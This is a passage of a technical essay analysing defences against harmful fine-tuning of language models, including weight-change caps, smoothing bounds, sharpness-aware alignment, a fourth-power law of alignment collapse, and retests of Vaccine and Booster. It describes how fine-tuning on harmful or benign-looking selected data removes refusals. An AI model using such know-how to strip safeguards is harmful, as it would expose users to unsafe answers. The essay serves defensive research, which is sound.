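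The 90% holds only if customers' runs resemble the trials. Guo notes that ordinary split-conformal coverage relies on exchangeability, meaning here that a new run must be statistically interchangeable with the trial runs, and that the variants for drifting data have different guarantees. An attacker who knows the list of trial runs can choose one that isn't on it. The percentage also counts all runs equally. If 5% of customers upload harmful data and all their runs leave the ball, coverage can still be 95%, even though the guarantee has failed in every case it was meant for. A provider can calibrate harmful runs separately, but then needs enough harmful trial runs.

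Repeated adjustment also weakens the conformal guarantee, which holds for a model fixed before its calibration runs began. If a provider keeps realigning a model until it fits one set of trials, the fit may be due to chance, and the provider needs a final set of unused runs to estimate the real coverage. Choosing the ρ with the best harmful score is reasonable as tuning, but it doesn't guarantee that the ball contains the shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes this point about any radius chosen heuristically.

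Finally, the procedure measures how far representations move, but not whether the movement does harm. Fine-tuning on legal contracts might shift them by 5 and leave every refusal intact, while fine-tuning on a few harmful examples might shift them by 2.5 and remove most of the refusals. If the provider sets the radius to cover the contracts, it sacrifices accuracy to protect against a harmless run. If the provider drops such runs from the list, a later customer whose dataset mixes contracts with a few harmful examples may produce a shift that no trial covered.

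## From a fine-tuning budget to a bound on harm

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can't fix the drift in advance, but it does control the number of steps, the learning rate and how far the weights may move. It could therefore guard against every change of the weights up to a length $r$, instead of every shift of the hidden representations:

$$\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le r}\ \bar\ell(w+\Delta)\ \le\ \tau$$

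Here $\Delta$ is the vector of changes to all the weights. Limiting $\Delta$ also limits drift, through the spectral norms discussed earlier, but this bound doesn't need that conversion. Using weight changes also avoids a difficulty with representation perturbations. Fine-tuning applies the same weight change to every prompt, so a single maximum belongs outside the average. The derivations and numerical examples below are original unless a source is named.

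### From steps to distance

In plain gradient descent, a step moves the weights by the learning rate times the length of the gradient. With learning rate $\eta$, gradients clipped to length $G$, and $T$ steps,

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\eta\,G\,T$$

With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a gradient norm clipped at 1, the weights can move a distance of at most 0.01 in 1,000 steps. AdamW moves them much faster because it rescales the gradient. One early step on 7 billion weights can have a length of $0.00001\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}\approx0.84$.

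A hosting provider can enforce the limit directly instead of relying on such estimates. After each step, it can measure the distance from the aligned weights and, if this exceeds $r$, shrink the total change back to length $r$. The containment condition then holds for any data and optimizer, although anyone who downloads public weights can leave out the cap. The provider still needs an $r$ that provably limits harm and lets the model learn the customer's task.

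### Flat in most directions, steep in the worst

Chen and colleagues (the loss-landscape group, not the VAA group) measured how far a model's weights can move before it stops working. They added random Gaussian noise to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B. Its coding score stayed near 0.88 for noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.002, then fell to 0.54 at 0.0045 and to zero at 0.006. They call the flat region a basin, and found one nearly twice as wide in the 32-billion-parameter version.

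The basin has a flat floor only when the score counts answers as right or wrong. The model's answer probabilities change smoothly, so the alignment loss can rise inside the basin before any answer changes.

In the most damaging direction, every capability collapsed at the smallest distance Chen and colleagues plotted. Where fine-tuning falls between these extremes depends on the data. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its officially fine-tuned version behaved much like random noise, while the basin was narrower along the direction of Alpaca training. Along the direction given by ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

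Adding noise of 0.003 to each of 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 251. But, as with noise in the representations, it typically moves the model only 0.003 along any one fixed direction. If moving 0.01 along a single direction were enough to ruin the model, fewer than one noise sample in a thousand would move it that far in that direction.

### What Gaussian smoothing guarantees

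Chen and colleagues nevertheless derive a bound that covers the worst direction, using randomized smoothing, a technique first developed to protect classifiers against adversarial inputs. Let $S(w)$ be the share of test prompts that a model with weights $w$ answers safely. Its average under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ per weight is

$$p(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[S(w+\varepsilon)\big]$$

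The theorem is that for every weight change $\Delta$,

$$p(w+\Delta)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(p(w)\big)-\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of safe and unsafe weights, in which a flat boundary perpendicular to $\Delta$ separates them. If 95% of the noisy models are safe, the boundary lies 1.645 standard deviations from the centre of the noise. Fine-tuning that moves the centre one standard deviation towards the boundary leaves a gap of 0.645 standard deviations, so 74% of the noisy models are still safe. A model with this boundary would meet the bound exactly, so $p$, $\sigma$ and $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ alone can't give a tighter bound.

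With noise of 0.01 per weight and a starting safe rate of 95%, the guarantee falls quickly as $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ grows. The last column shows a simpler bound from the same paper, in which the safe rate falls by at most $\lVert\Delta\rVert/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$.

| Length of weight change | Guaranteed average safe rate | Simpler bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 55% |
| 0.02 | 36% | 15% |
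| 0.03 | 9% | 0% |

For the plain gradient descent example, 1,000 steps would keep a guarantee of 74% and 2,000 steps a guarantee of 36%.

The theorem assumes that the score lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't require a smooth network or restrict the data or optimizer. The provider must estimate the starting rate by sampling, and Chen and colleagues used 100,000 samples.

The main limitation is that $p$ describes an average over noisy copies of the model. The fine-tuned model without noise could be completely unsafe, because a single point in weight space has no effect on the average. To benefit from the guarantee, the provider would have to add fresh noise to the weights after fine-tuning. The theorem does not cover someone who sees the noise before choosing the weight change.

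A single noisy copy can also be much worse than the average. If the average safe rate is 74%, as many as 52% of the copies could have a safe rate of 50% or less. Chen and colleagues give a tighter limit on this variation, but it applies only to scores with a finite slope. This excludes a score that counts safe and unsafe answers, because it jumps whenever an answer switches between safe and unsafe.

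The guarantee is also an average over prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a limit on average safety degradation still permits serious regressions on a nontrivial share of prompts. If the guaranteed safe rate is 74%, the unsafe 26% could include every request about weapons.

### Weight changes in real runs

The theorem divides $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, the combined length of the changes to all the weights, by $\sigma$, the noise on a single weight. The combined length of the noise, 251 in the example above, doesn't enter the formula.

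Chen and colleagues measured a weight change of 0.071 after a short run on harmful examples and 3.14 after an epoch of Alpaca. Both are tiny compared with 251, so they place the runs inside the basin. But 0.071 is about seven times a $\sigma$ of 0.01, and at that distance a 95% safe rate gives a guarantee of practically zero. They acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the guaranteed region, whose size they give as 0.01.

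Their example is hard to check because they give its noise level as 0.003 in the main text and 0.03 in an appendix. From their starting rate of 90%, a weight change of 0.01 would leave a guaranteed rate of 2% if the noise level is 0.003 and 83% if it is 0.03. For the run that changed the weights by 0.071, the guaranteed rate is only 14% even with a noise level of 0.03.

Adding more noise would not solve the problem. To keep a guarantee of 74% after the Alpaca run, starting from 95%, $\sigma$ would have to be 3.14, more than 500 times the noise at which the coding score reached zero.

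Chen and colleagues also propose that the damage from random noise is an empirical upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. Their measurements contradict this at equal distances. In a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters, noise that moved the model a distance of about 169 raised the loss on general text from 3.05 to 3.29. Fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web pages, raised it to 6.26 at a distance of only 1.7.

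### Sharpness-aware training

If the guaranteed region is too small, a provider can try to train a model that tolerates larger weight changes. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, applies the min-max idea to weights:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \bar\ell(w+\epsilon)$$

SAM approximates the maximum with a single gradient step, as VAA does, so it doesn't certify a value of $\tau$.

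*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to safety. Its method, ShaPO, perturbs only the parameters that appear to matter most for safe answers. To find these, it trains a linear classifier to separate safe from unsafe responses by their last-layer hidden representations. Neurons in the MLP modules can add vectors to a representation, and ShaPO selects the 1% of these vectors that align best with the classifier's direction. Perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in loss.

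For a small radius, Yang and colleagues approximate the worst-case loss as

$$\bar\ell(w)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla_{\mathcal S}\bar\ell(w)\rVert+\frac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}(H_{\mathcal S})$$

where $\mathcal S$ marks the selected parameters and $\lambda_{\max}(H_{\mathcal S})$ is the highest curvature of the loss among them. If the gradient is close to zero, the loss stays below a limit $\tau$ up to a distance of about

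$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(\tau-\bar\ell(w))}{\lambda_{\max}(H_{\mathcal S})}}$$

The measured curvature was 25.2 in the original LLaMA-3-8B and 6.2 after ShaPO. With a starting loss of 0.05 and a limit of 0.40, the distance to that limit doubles from 0.17 to 0.33. This is only an estimate, since the curvature can change as the weights move. ShaPO also doesn't account for all of the improvement, since ordinary DPO training brought the curvature down to 15.0, and Dr.DPO, a distributionally robust variant, brought it down to 9.5.

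On four safety benchmarks unlike the training data, LLaMA-3-8B gave unsafe answers 22.9% of the time after DPO, 2.1% after Dr.DPO and 1.4% after the version of ShaPO that needs no separate reward model. The ShaPO figure appears to come from adding ShaPO to Dr.DPO. When Yang and colleagues added it to plain DPO, the unsafe rate fell only from 28.8% to 26.3% according to one classifier, and perturbing all the weights gave 26.8%. Their main experiments cover unfamiliar prompts and mislabelled preferences, so they don't show whether the flatter model still refuses harmful requests after a customer fine-tunes it.

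Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, aim a similar objective directly at harmful fine-tuning. As in Booster, $H(w)$ is the model's loss on harmful answers, which should stay high. Their alignment stage tries to minimize

$$s(w)=H(w)-\min_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\rho}H(w+\Delta)$$

which is the most that any weight change of length at most $\rho$ can lower the harmful loss. If a provider knew $s$ exactly, it would have the bound it wants. With $H(w)=8$ and $s=0.5$, no fine-tuning run within $\rho$ could bring the average loss below 7.5. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues estimate the minimum with one gradient step, so the real $s$ may be larger. The bound also applies only to the harmful answers in the provider's dataset, and an attacker may train the model to give others.

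With a fixed weight on this penalty, the method reduces to Booster. Antibody adjusts the weight at each step and drops the penalty when the alignment update is already flattening the harmful loss enough. Nguyen and colleagues warn that any alignment-stage defence may fail if fine-tuning runs for many steps or uses a high learning rate, so they also give less weight during fine-tuning to examples that look harmful.

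Simply raising $\rho$ can make the model harder to train. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Incorruptible Neural Networks* that, for image classifiers, SAM protected better than noise training against small random changes to the weights, but worse against large ones. Large perturbations during training moved the model to regions where the gradient nearly vanished, leaving little signal to learn from. Gradually increasing the perturbation reduced the problem.

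Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments show the same pattern for fine-tuning. They pretrained one model with SAM and another with random noise added to its weights, then fine-tuned both on C4. At a distance of 1.7, the loss on general text was 3.59 for the SAM model, 3.84 for the noise-trained model and 6.26 after ordinary pretraining. At a distance of 3.9, the losses were 8.26, 6.69 and 8.53, in the same order. Training for flatness clearly slowed the damage, but SAM's advantage had almost disappeared at the longer distance. Guo and colleagues found that ASAM, an adaptive form of SAM, reduced the early loss of refusals during benign fine-tuning but protected less as the amount of data grew.

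### Why a harmless start can turn harmful

A weight-ball bound allows for every direction of weight change, although a customer fine-tuning on recipes or homework problems isn't looking for the worst one. Such benign fine-tuning still often does more harm than a random update should. If safety depends on ten directions among 7 billion, a random update has only about 1.4 billionths of its squared length in them, so it should be nearly harmless. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation based on how the update direction changes during fine-tuning.

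Let $g(w)$ be the gradient of the customer's loss, and $F$ the Fisher information matrix, which describes the curvature of the alignment loss at the aligned weights. Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model already fits its alignment data perfectly, so a small change $\Delta$ raises the alignment loss by about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$. Their theory has three conditions:

1. A few sensitive directions contain nearly all the curvature in $F$, and the curvature along each is at least $\lambda$.
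2. The customer's gradient starts out almost at right angles to those directions.
3. As training follows the gradient, the gradient turns towards them. The vector $\nabla g\,g$ describes this turn, and $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\rVert$ is at least some positive number $\gamma$, where $P$ keeps only the sensitive part of a vector.

They call the turn in the third condition curvature coupling. To see its effect, treat training as continuous movement down the gradient, so that time $t$ is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. Early in training, the weights have moved by

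$$w(t)-w(0)=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\nabla g\,g+O(t^3)$$

By the second condition, the term in $t$ produces almost no movement along the sensitive directions, so movement along them comes mainly from the term in $t^2$ and grows with the square of time. The alignment loss grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with the fourth power of time.

An example with two weights makes this concrete. Let $a$ be a direction that helps with the customer's task and $b$ a direction that damages refusals, and let the customer's loss be $-a-kab$. At $a=b=0$, its gradient has no component along $b$. As $a$ grows, however, moving along $b$ begins to help with the task too, and training moves the weights to $a\approx t$ and $b\approx kt^2/2$. If the alignment loss is $\tfrac12\lambda b^2$, it becomes $\lambda k^2t^4/8$. With $\lambda=100$ and $k=0.2$, this is $0.5\,t^4$:

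| Time | Alignment loss | Probability of the safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.03% |

Each doubling of training time multiplies the loss by 16. A provider that tested the model at time 0.5 would see almost no damage, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that twice as much training would be safe. With harmful data, the gradient usually points partly along the sensitive directions from the start, so the loss grows with the square of time instead. Damage then appears sooner, but each doubling multiplies it by only four.

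The general result is that alignment loss rises by at least order $\gamma^2t^4$. Springer and colleagues state the bound as $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, but their proof gives $\gamma^2t^4$, because $\gamma$ already includes the curvature. The bound applies only early in training, once the turn toward the sensitive directions outweighs any small initial component along them. Because it is a lower bound, the actual damage may be much greater, so a provider can't use it to set a safe number of steps.

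Springer and colleagues call the degradation "structurally inevitable" under these conditions, which is more than their proof supports. The proof leaves an error term of order $t^3$, and for small $t$ that is larger than $t^4$. This isn't just a technicality. Replace the alignment loss in the example with

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(b-\frac{k a^2}{2}\right)^2$$

This is a curved valley with the same curvature at the start, so all three conditions still hold. But the valley bends the same way as the training path, and at time 1 the alignment loss is about 0.00005 instead of 0.5. An appendix to the paper excludes this valley by requiring the coupling to outweigh the rotation of the sensitive directions, but the proof there has the same error term. The fourth-power law is therefore a plausible account of how benign training can go wrong, but the three conditions alone don't guarantee it.

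### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated their answers to 520 harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives six of the eight conditions, including the models before fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
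| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| School mathematics | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca examples picked to damage safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

They conclude that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two LoRA runs on Llama left the score essentially unchanged, at 1.10 against 1.11. Fine-tuning on mathematics data moved Qwen most of the way to the score for harmful data but barely affected Llama.

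To test whether geometry explains these differences, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score, $\Delta^\top F\Delta$, for each module's weight change, after compressing the vectors to 4,096 numbers. With full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage, though it didn't single out the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. They suggest this is because LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original $F$ doesn't describe. Computing the score requires the finished weight change, so it can be used to flag a completed run before anyone tests the model's answers, but not to predict the damage from the dataset alone.

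They also found that a few directions contained most of the curvature, as the first condition requires. However, they estimated each $F$ from 100 examples, which weakens this evidence because a matrix built that way can have curvature in at most 100 directions. Guo and colleagues provide a better comparison, since they made the same kind of estimate for safety and for science questions. The top direction held 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for science. Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling or track how the damage grew over time, so the third condition and the fourth power remain untested.

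### Sensitivity and coupling

The law is most useful for separating what a provider can change from what it can't. Write $\kappa$ for the length of $P\,\nabla g\,g$, the turn towards the sensitive directions before any weighting by curvature. Since $\gamma$ can be as large as $\sqrt\lambda\,\kappa$ or larger, the predicted loss is at least

$$\frac{\lambda\,\kappa^2\,t^4}{8}$$

Robust training could reduce the sensitivity $\lambda$, but the time before the predicted loss reaches a given limit grows only with the fourth root of that reduction. A fourfold reduction, like the one measured for ShaPO, lengthens this time by a factor of only $4^{1/4}\approx1.4$. Doubling the time requires a 16-fold reduction, and increasing it tenfold requires a 10,000-fold reduction.

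Curvature can also be low because the model is confident. When a model chooses between a safe and an unsafe answer, the curvature that Guo and colleagues measure is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the safe answer. Raising $p$ from 90% to 99% cuts the curvature by a factor of 100. But the margin that fine-tuning must overcome to reverse the choice, $\log(p/(1-p))$, only about doubles, from 2.2 to 4.6.

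This may be part of why flat models still fail. Guo and colleagues found that alignment cut the safety curvature by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers, yet fine-tuning on 100 benign examples removed many refusals. During this fine-tuning, the curvature of one MLP matrix in the last layer rose 11.2-fold for safety, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. The fourth-power law uses the initial curvature, so it leaves out this increase.

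The coupling $\kappa$ comes from the customer's loss, which worst-case alignment training doesn't use. Such training may change $\kappa$ as a side effect, because it changes the weights at which the customer starts, but nothing in its objective makes $\kappa$ smaller. Methods that simulate fine-tuning, such as TAR, could reduce $\kappa$ for the runs they simulate. A true bound over the whole weight ball would make $\kappa$ irrelevant inside the ball, since it would hold along every path there, but SAM and ShaPO don't provide one.

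A certificate based only on a model's information content at release has a similar limit. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that it can't guarantee that removed behaviour will be slow to return.

A hosting provider does see the customer's data before training starts, so it could estimate the coupling for each job. Springer and colleagues recommend this but describe the necessary curvature analysis as computationally prohibitive. At the starting weights, at least, the calculation may be affordable, because two gradients of the customer's loss give the turn approximately:

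$$\nabla g\,g\ \approx\ \frac{g\big(w+h\,g(w)\big)-g(w)}{h}$$

for a small number $h$. The provider would then multiply this vector by the alignment gradient of each of, say, 100 safety examples and average the squares. If a few directions really do contain nearly all the curvature, the result is close to $\gamma^2$ for plain gradient descent, though AdamW would follow a different path. A high value would justify a tighter cap on the weight change or a closer check of the finished model. A low value wouldn't show that the job is safe, because $\gamma$ sets a minimum for the predicted damage and not a maximum.

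## Testing the bound on real fine-tuning runs

None of the limits derived so far is both proved and wide enough for ordinary fine-tuning, so a provider has to fine-tune a robustly aligned model and measure how harmful it can become. The final harmful score is not enough by itself, because a bad score may mean that fine-tuning moved the representations beyond the radius ρ, that training underestimated the worst-case loss inside it, or that the model was unsafe to begin with. The test procedure, derivations and invented numbers below are original unless the text names a source.

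### The test in order

1. Before any fine-tuning, measure the harmful score, the alignment loss and the accuracy on ordinary tasks. Do this for the robustly aligned model and for a model aligned in the ordinary way on the same data.
2. Fine-tune both models on clean data and on mixtures with, say, 5% and 20% harmful examples. Vary the learning rate, the length of the run and the method (LoRA on the attention modules, LoRA on all modules, full fine-tuning), and repeat each setting with several random seeds.
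3. At each checkpoint, measure the drift and the vectors that fine-tuning has added, using harmful prompts that appear in neither training set.
4. Compare the length of those vectors with ρ.
5. Search the ball of radius ρ for perturbations that push the average loss above the claimed limit τ, with many steps and many starting points.
6. Report the change in harmful score since step 1 and its spread over the runs, next to the change in task accuracy.

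An example from the survey by Li and colleagues shows why the refusal rate before an attack matters. They merged a malicious adapter into Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had refused only 2% of a set of jailbreak prompts before the merge. The merged model complied with 95% of those prompts, so the adapter had almost no effect. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the same attack cut refusals from 99% to 9%.

The choice of runs matters just as much. In the same survey, one epoch of LoRA on 5,000 Alpaca examples raised the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 82% to 95%. Overfitting all the model's weights to ten harmless question-and-answer pairs lowered the rate from 74% to 6%. (The two experiments used different numbers of harmful prompts.) A provider who tried only the LoRA run would conclude that benign data did no damage.

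A content filter can't find the harmless-looking examples that do the most damage. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores each example by how far its training update points against the gradient of a safety measure, then removes the highest-scoring examples. A tester could use the same score to include some of these examples in the benign trial runs. Hu and colleagues also warn that small choices in the evaluation can greatly change measured safety, so the prompts, the system prompt and the classifier should stay the same before and after fine-tuning.

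Under the fourth-power law, a run can look harmless if it stops shortly before the damage appears, so the trial runs should last at least as long as the longest run the provider will allow. Checkpoints from a long run can replace shorter runs if the learning-rate schedule is the same. Three data mixtures, two learning rates, three methods and three seeds then require 54 runs for each model.

To obtain the added vectors, the tester runs the fine-tuned model on a prompt with its safe answer and saves every layer's input, then feeds each input to the same layer of the aligned model and subtracts the outputs. This takes about one extra forward pass per prompt. Drift is also worth recording because published papers report it, but it can't replace the added vectors. The tester has to compare the added vectors with the radius that each prompt received in training, which is about 0.89 for Vaccine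 with ρ = 2 and batches of five.

The search is practical to run. Fifty steps from ten starting points on 200 new prompts take 100,000 forward-and-backward passes, counted per prompt, which is half the 200,000 in Vaccine's alignment stage (2,000 examples, 50 epochs, two passes each). Some starting points should come from the trial runs. The tester can shrink each vector measured in those runs to length ρ and compute the loss there. If the average loss is above τ, the limit is false and the tester can skip the search.

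A reported change is less reliable when results vary more between runs. Suppose the harmful score starts at 20% and three runs end at 24%, 31% and 44%. The average rise is 13 points, but its 95% confidence interval is −12 to 38 points. Ten runs with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to between 6 and 20 points.

### Vaccine before and after fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues took several of these measurements for Vaccine. In the film-review run described at the start, the ordinarily aligned model's drift began to rise about 500 steps before its alignment loss did. The Vaccine model drifted less, and its alignment loss stayed low even late in the run.

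The order of events fits Huang and colleagues' conjecture that drift causes the loss of alignment, but the growing weight change could instead drive both. The curves cover only the alignment data, so they don't show what happened on unseen prompts. Huang and colleagues also didn't compare the drift with ρ, so it is unknown whether any run stayed inside the ball.

One comparison used fine-tuning data that was 10% harmful. Before fine-tuning, the Vaccine model's harmful score, the share of test prompts that it answered unsafely, was 43.8%. It rose to 48.2% after fine-tuning on film reviews, 47.8% on news classification and 69.4% on school mathematics. The mathematics runs had at least ten times as many steps as the others, so the 25.6-point rise may be due more to the length of the run than to the task.

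The rise of 4.4 points on film reviews is 22 more unsafe answers out of 500. If both scores came from the same prompts and no other answers changed, the standard error of the rise is 0.9 points. If the answers before and after were unrelated, it is 3.1 points, and the rise could be due to chance. Counting how many answers changed in each direction would show which case applies.

Vaccine was already 6.2 points safer than ordinary alignment after fine-tuning on clean film-review data. The table therefore shows how much each model's harmful score rose above its own clean-data score as Huang and colleagues added harmful examples.

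| Harmful share | Rise after ordinary alignment | Rise after Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 20% | 11.4 points | 14.2 points |

With 10% harmful data, the two models lost nearly the same amount of safety, and with 20%, Vaccine lost slightly more. The standard error is about 4.4 points on each comparison, so none of the differences is reliable. Still, most of Vaccine's advantage at 10% was also present after fine-tuning on no harmful data. It may even have existed before fine-tuning, since clean fine-tuning left Vaccine at 42.4%, close to where it started. A starting score for the ordinarily aligned model would show whether it did, but the before-and-after comparison doesn't include one.

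### How a near-zero alignment loss hides unsafe answers

An alignment loss below 0.01 seems hard to reconcile with a model that answers almost half of harmful prompts unsafely. Memorization may explain this, because the loss is measured on the alignment pairs, which the model saw 50 times each, while the harmful score is measured on new prompts.

The loss can also be misleading on the alignment prompts. For each token, it measures how likely the model is to continue the safe answer when all the earlier tokens are already safe. Suppose the model starts a 100-token refusal with 60% probability and, once it has started, almost certainly completes it. The first token has a loss of 0.51 and the others almost none, so the average loss per token is about 0.005. But 40% of the answers the model samples begin some other way, and the loss doesn't measure how those continue.

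Two measurements can separate these explanations: the alignment loss on new pairs of harmful prompts and safe answers, and the harmful score on the alignment prompts. If the loss is low on the alignment pairs but high on the new ones, the model has memorized the alignment pairs. If the model often answers the alignment prompts harmfully despite the low loss, memorization can't be the explanation, and the tester should then look at the first few tokens, the reference answers and the classifier.

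Refusal rates can mislead in a similar way. Li and colleagues point out that matching phrases such as "I cannot" detects only whether a refusal occurred, not whether it was effective, and they recommend also reporting a classifier's judgement.

### Harm at constant drift

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, May 2026) tested the drift conjecture more directly. Its main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 20 epochs on four tasks with 10% harmful data. The harmful score averaged 70.7% after plain fine-tuning, 62.5% with Vaccine and 5.7% with the paper's own method. That method acts during fine-tuning, so unlike Vaccine, it works only where the provider controls that training.

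They also ran two stress tests in which they fine-tuned models on harmful examples. One test penalized drift from the aligned model's representations, and the other penalized drift from its weights.

| Quantity held down | Value early in the run | Value late in the run | Harmful score early | Harmful score late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drift per layer | about 35 (step 120) | about 35 (step 480) | 12% | 59% |
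| Distance of the weights | 0.90 (step 60) | 0.88 (step 600) | 8% | 73% |

Unrestricted fine-tuning on harmless film reviews moved the model further on both measures. Its weights, for example, moved by more than 2.

The same amount of drift went with harmful scores of 12% and 59%, so no rule can reliably predict harm from the amount of drift alone. Keeping drift below that of a benign run doesn't make a model safe either. Providers would have the same problem if they capped the weight change. A cap of 0.9 would limit customers to less than half the weight change of the film-review run, but a harmful run could still reach a score of 73%.

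Lu and colleagues go further and conclude that the size of the drift is "decoupled from safety". That can't hold for every size of drift, because if no layer's output changed for any prompt, the answers wouldn't change either. Their experiments show that a drift of 35 was large enough to allow substantial harm in the model they tested, and that the direction of the drift matters as well as its size.

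### Whether this tests the robust bound

The guarantee applies to a model trained to withstand perturbations, so a stress test of it has to start from such a model. The appendix to *Safety Anchor* lists the data, penalties and number of steps for these runs but mentions no perturbation training, so the models were apparently aligned in the ordinary way. Vaccine prepares a model to stay safe when drift occurs. It doesn't restrict drift during fine-tuning, although Lu and colleagues count it among the methods that keep a model safe by inhibiting drift.

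The distances don't match either. A combined radius of 2, divided equally over 32 layers, allows an added vector of about 0.35 at each layer. An average drift of 35 is about a hundred times as long. Layers can amplify small vectors from earlier layers, so the vectors that fine-tuning added may have been much shorter than the drift, but they probably didn't fit within a radius of 2. If they didn't, the containment condition failed and the guarantee would not have limited harm, even for a Vaccine model.

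The stress tests do put a floor under any guarantee for the model they used. Let $M(r)$ be the highest harmful score that any fine-tuning run can cause while the average drift stays at or below $r$. A run that reaches 59% at a drift of 35 proves that

$$M(35)\ \ge\ 59\%$$

for this model. A certificate that promised less at that distance would be false. The purpose of robust training is to produce a different model with a lower $M$, and whether it does so is exactly what remains untested.

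The missing experiment is to align one model with Vaccine and another in the ordinary way, then repeat the stress test on both with a penalty strong enough to keep the added vectors within ρ. If the Vaccine model's alignment loss rose above τ, the claimed bound would be wrong. If harm rose while the loss on the same prompts stayed below τ, the bound might be correct, but alignment loss would be the wrong quantity to bound.

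### Limiting drift at the last layer

The method that did best in *Safety Anchor* limits drift, which is further evidence that drift and safety are not completely separate. During fine-tuning, it penalizes movement of the last layer's output at the final token of eight harmful prompts. The harmful score on film reviews was 67.8% with no penalty, 76.8% with a penalty at layer 2, and 55.9% with one at layer 30. It fell to 5.8% only when the penalty was at layer 32, the last layer.

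This pattern fits the earlier argument that a limit at one layer misses whatever fine-tuning changes above it. A penalty at layer 30 leaves two layers free. After layer 32 there is only the output layer, which is frozen. If its weight vectors for a safe and an unsafe next token are $u_s$ and $u_h$, the safe token's lead is $(u_s-u_h)^\top h$. A drift of $\delta$ in the last layer's output changes that lead by at most

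$$\lVert u_s-u_h\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

If the safe token leads by 6 and the two vectors are 1.5 apart, the safe token stays ahead for any drift shorter than 4, however fine-tuning changed the layers below. The guarantee covers only one token on one prompt, and the method's penalty discourages drift but doesn't cap it.

Lu and colleagues attribute the protection on other prompts to their proximity to a harmful anchor prompt. Unseen harmful prompts had an average mean squared distance of 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless ones. But all the harmless prompts came from the film-review task, so some of the gap may reflect their format rather than their harmlessness.

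*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found much less separation in five Llama and Qwen models, where harmful and helpful prompts produced overlapping representations. Removing the main directions of the alignment update from a fine-tuning run with 20% harmful data reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together. A test of any last-layer defence should therefore include harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The four tasks in *Safety Anchor* were not designed to test a defence on such questions.

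### Independent retests

Several groups have retested Vaccine and Booster, usually as baselines for their own methods. The table compares average harmful scores. Scores are comparable only within a row, because tasks and data differ between rows.

| Study | Model | Ordinary alignment or plain fine-tuning | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 53.2% | 46.4% | not tested |
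| Targeted Vaccine study | Llama2-7B | 39.5% | 28.0% | not tested |
| VAA study | Llama, 7 billion parameters | 34.5% | 31.3% | 34.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 13.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen-2-7B | 26.5% | 25.5% | 3.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 37.6% | 47.2% | 23.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma-1.1-7B | 67.6% | 61.6% | 58.6% |

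The table leaves out the Qwen2.5-7B results from *Safety Anchor* because three of Vaccine's four scores, and its average, are identical to its Llama scores, which suggests a copying error. The averages for Nguyen and colleagues cover the three tasks they ran on every model, with three random seeds and 20% harmful data. On a fourth task, general instructions, Vaccine did worse still, at 55.9% against 39.5% for ordinary alignment, but they ran that comparison only once.

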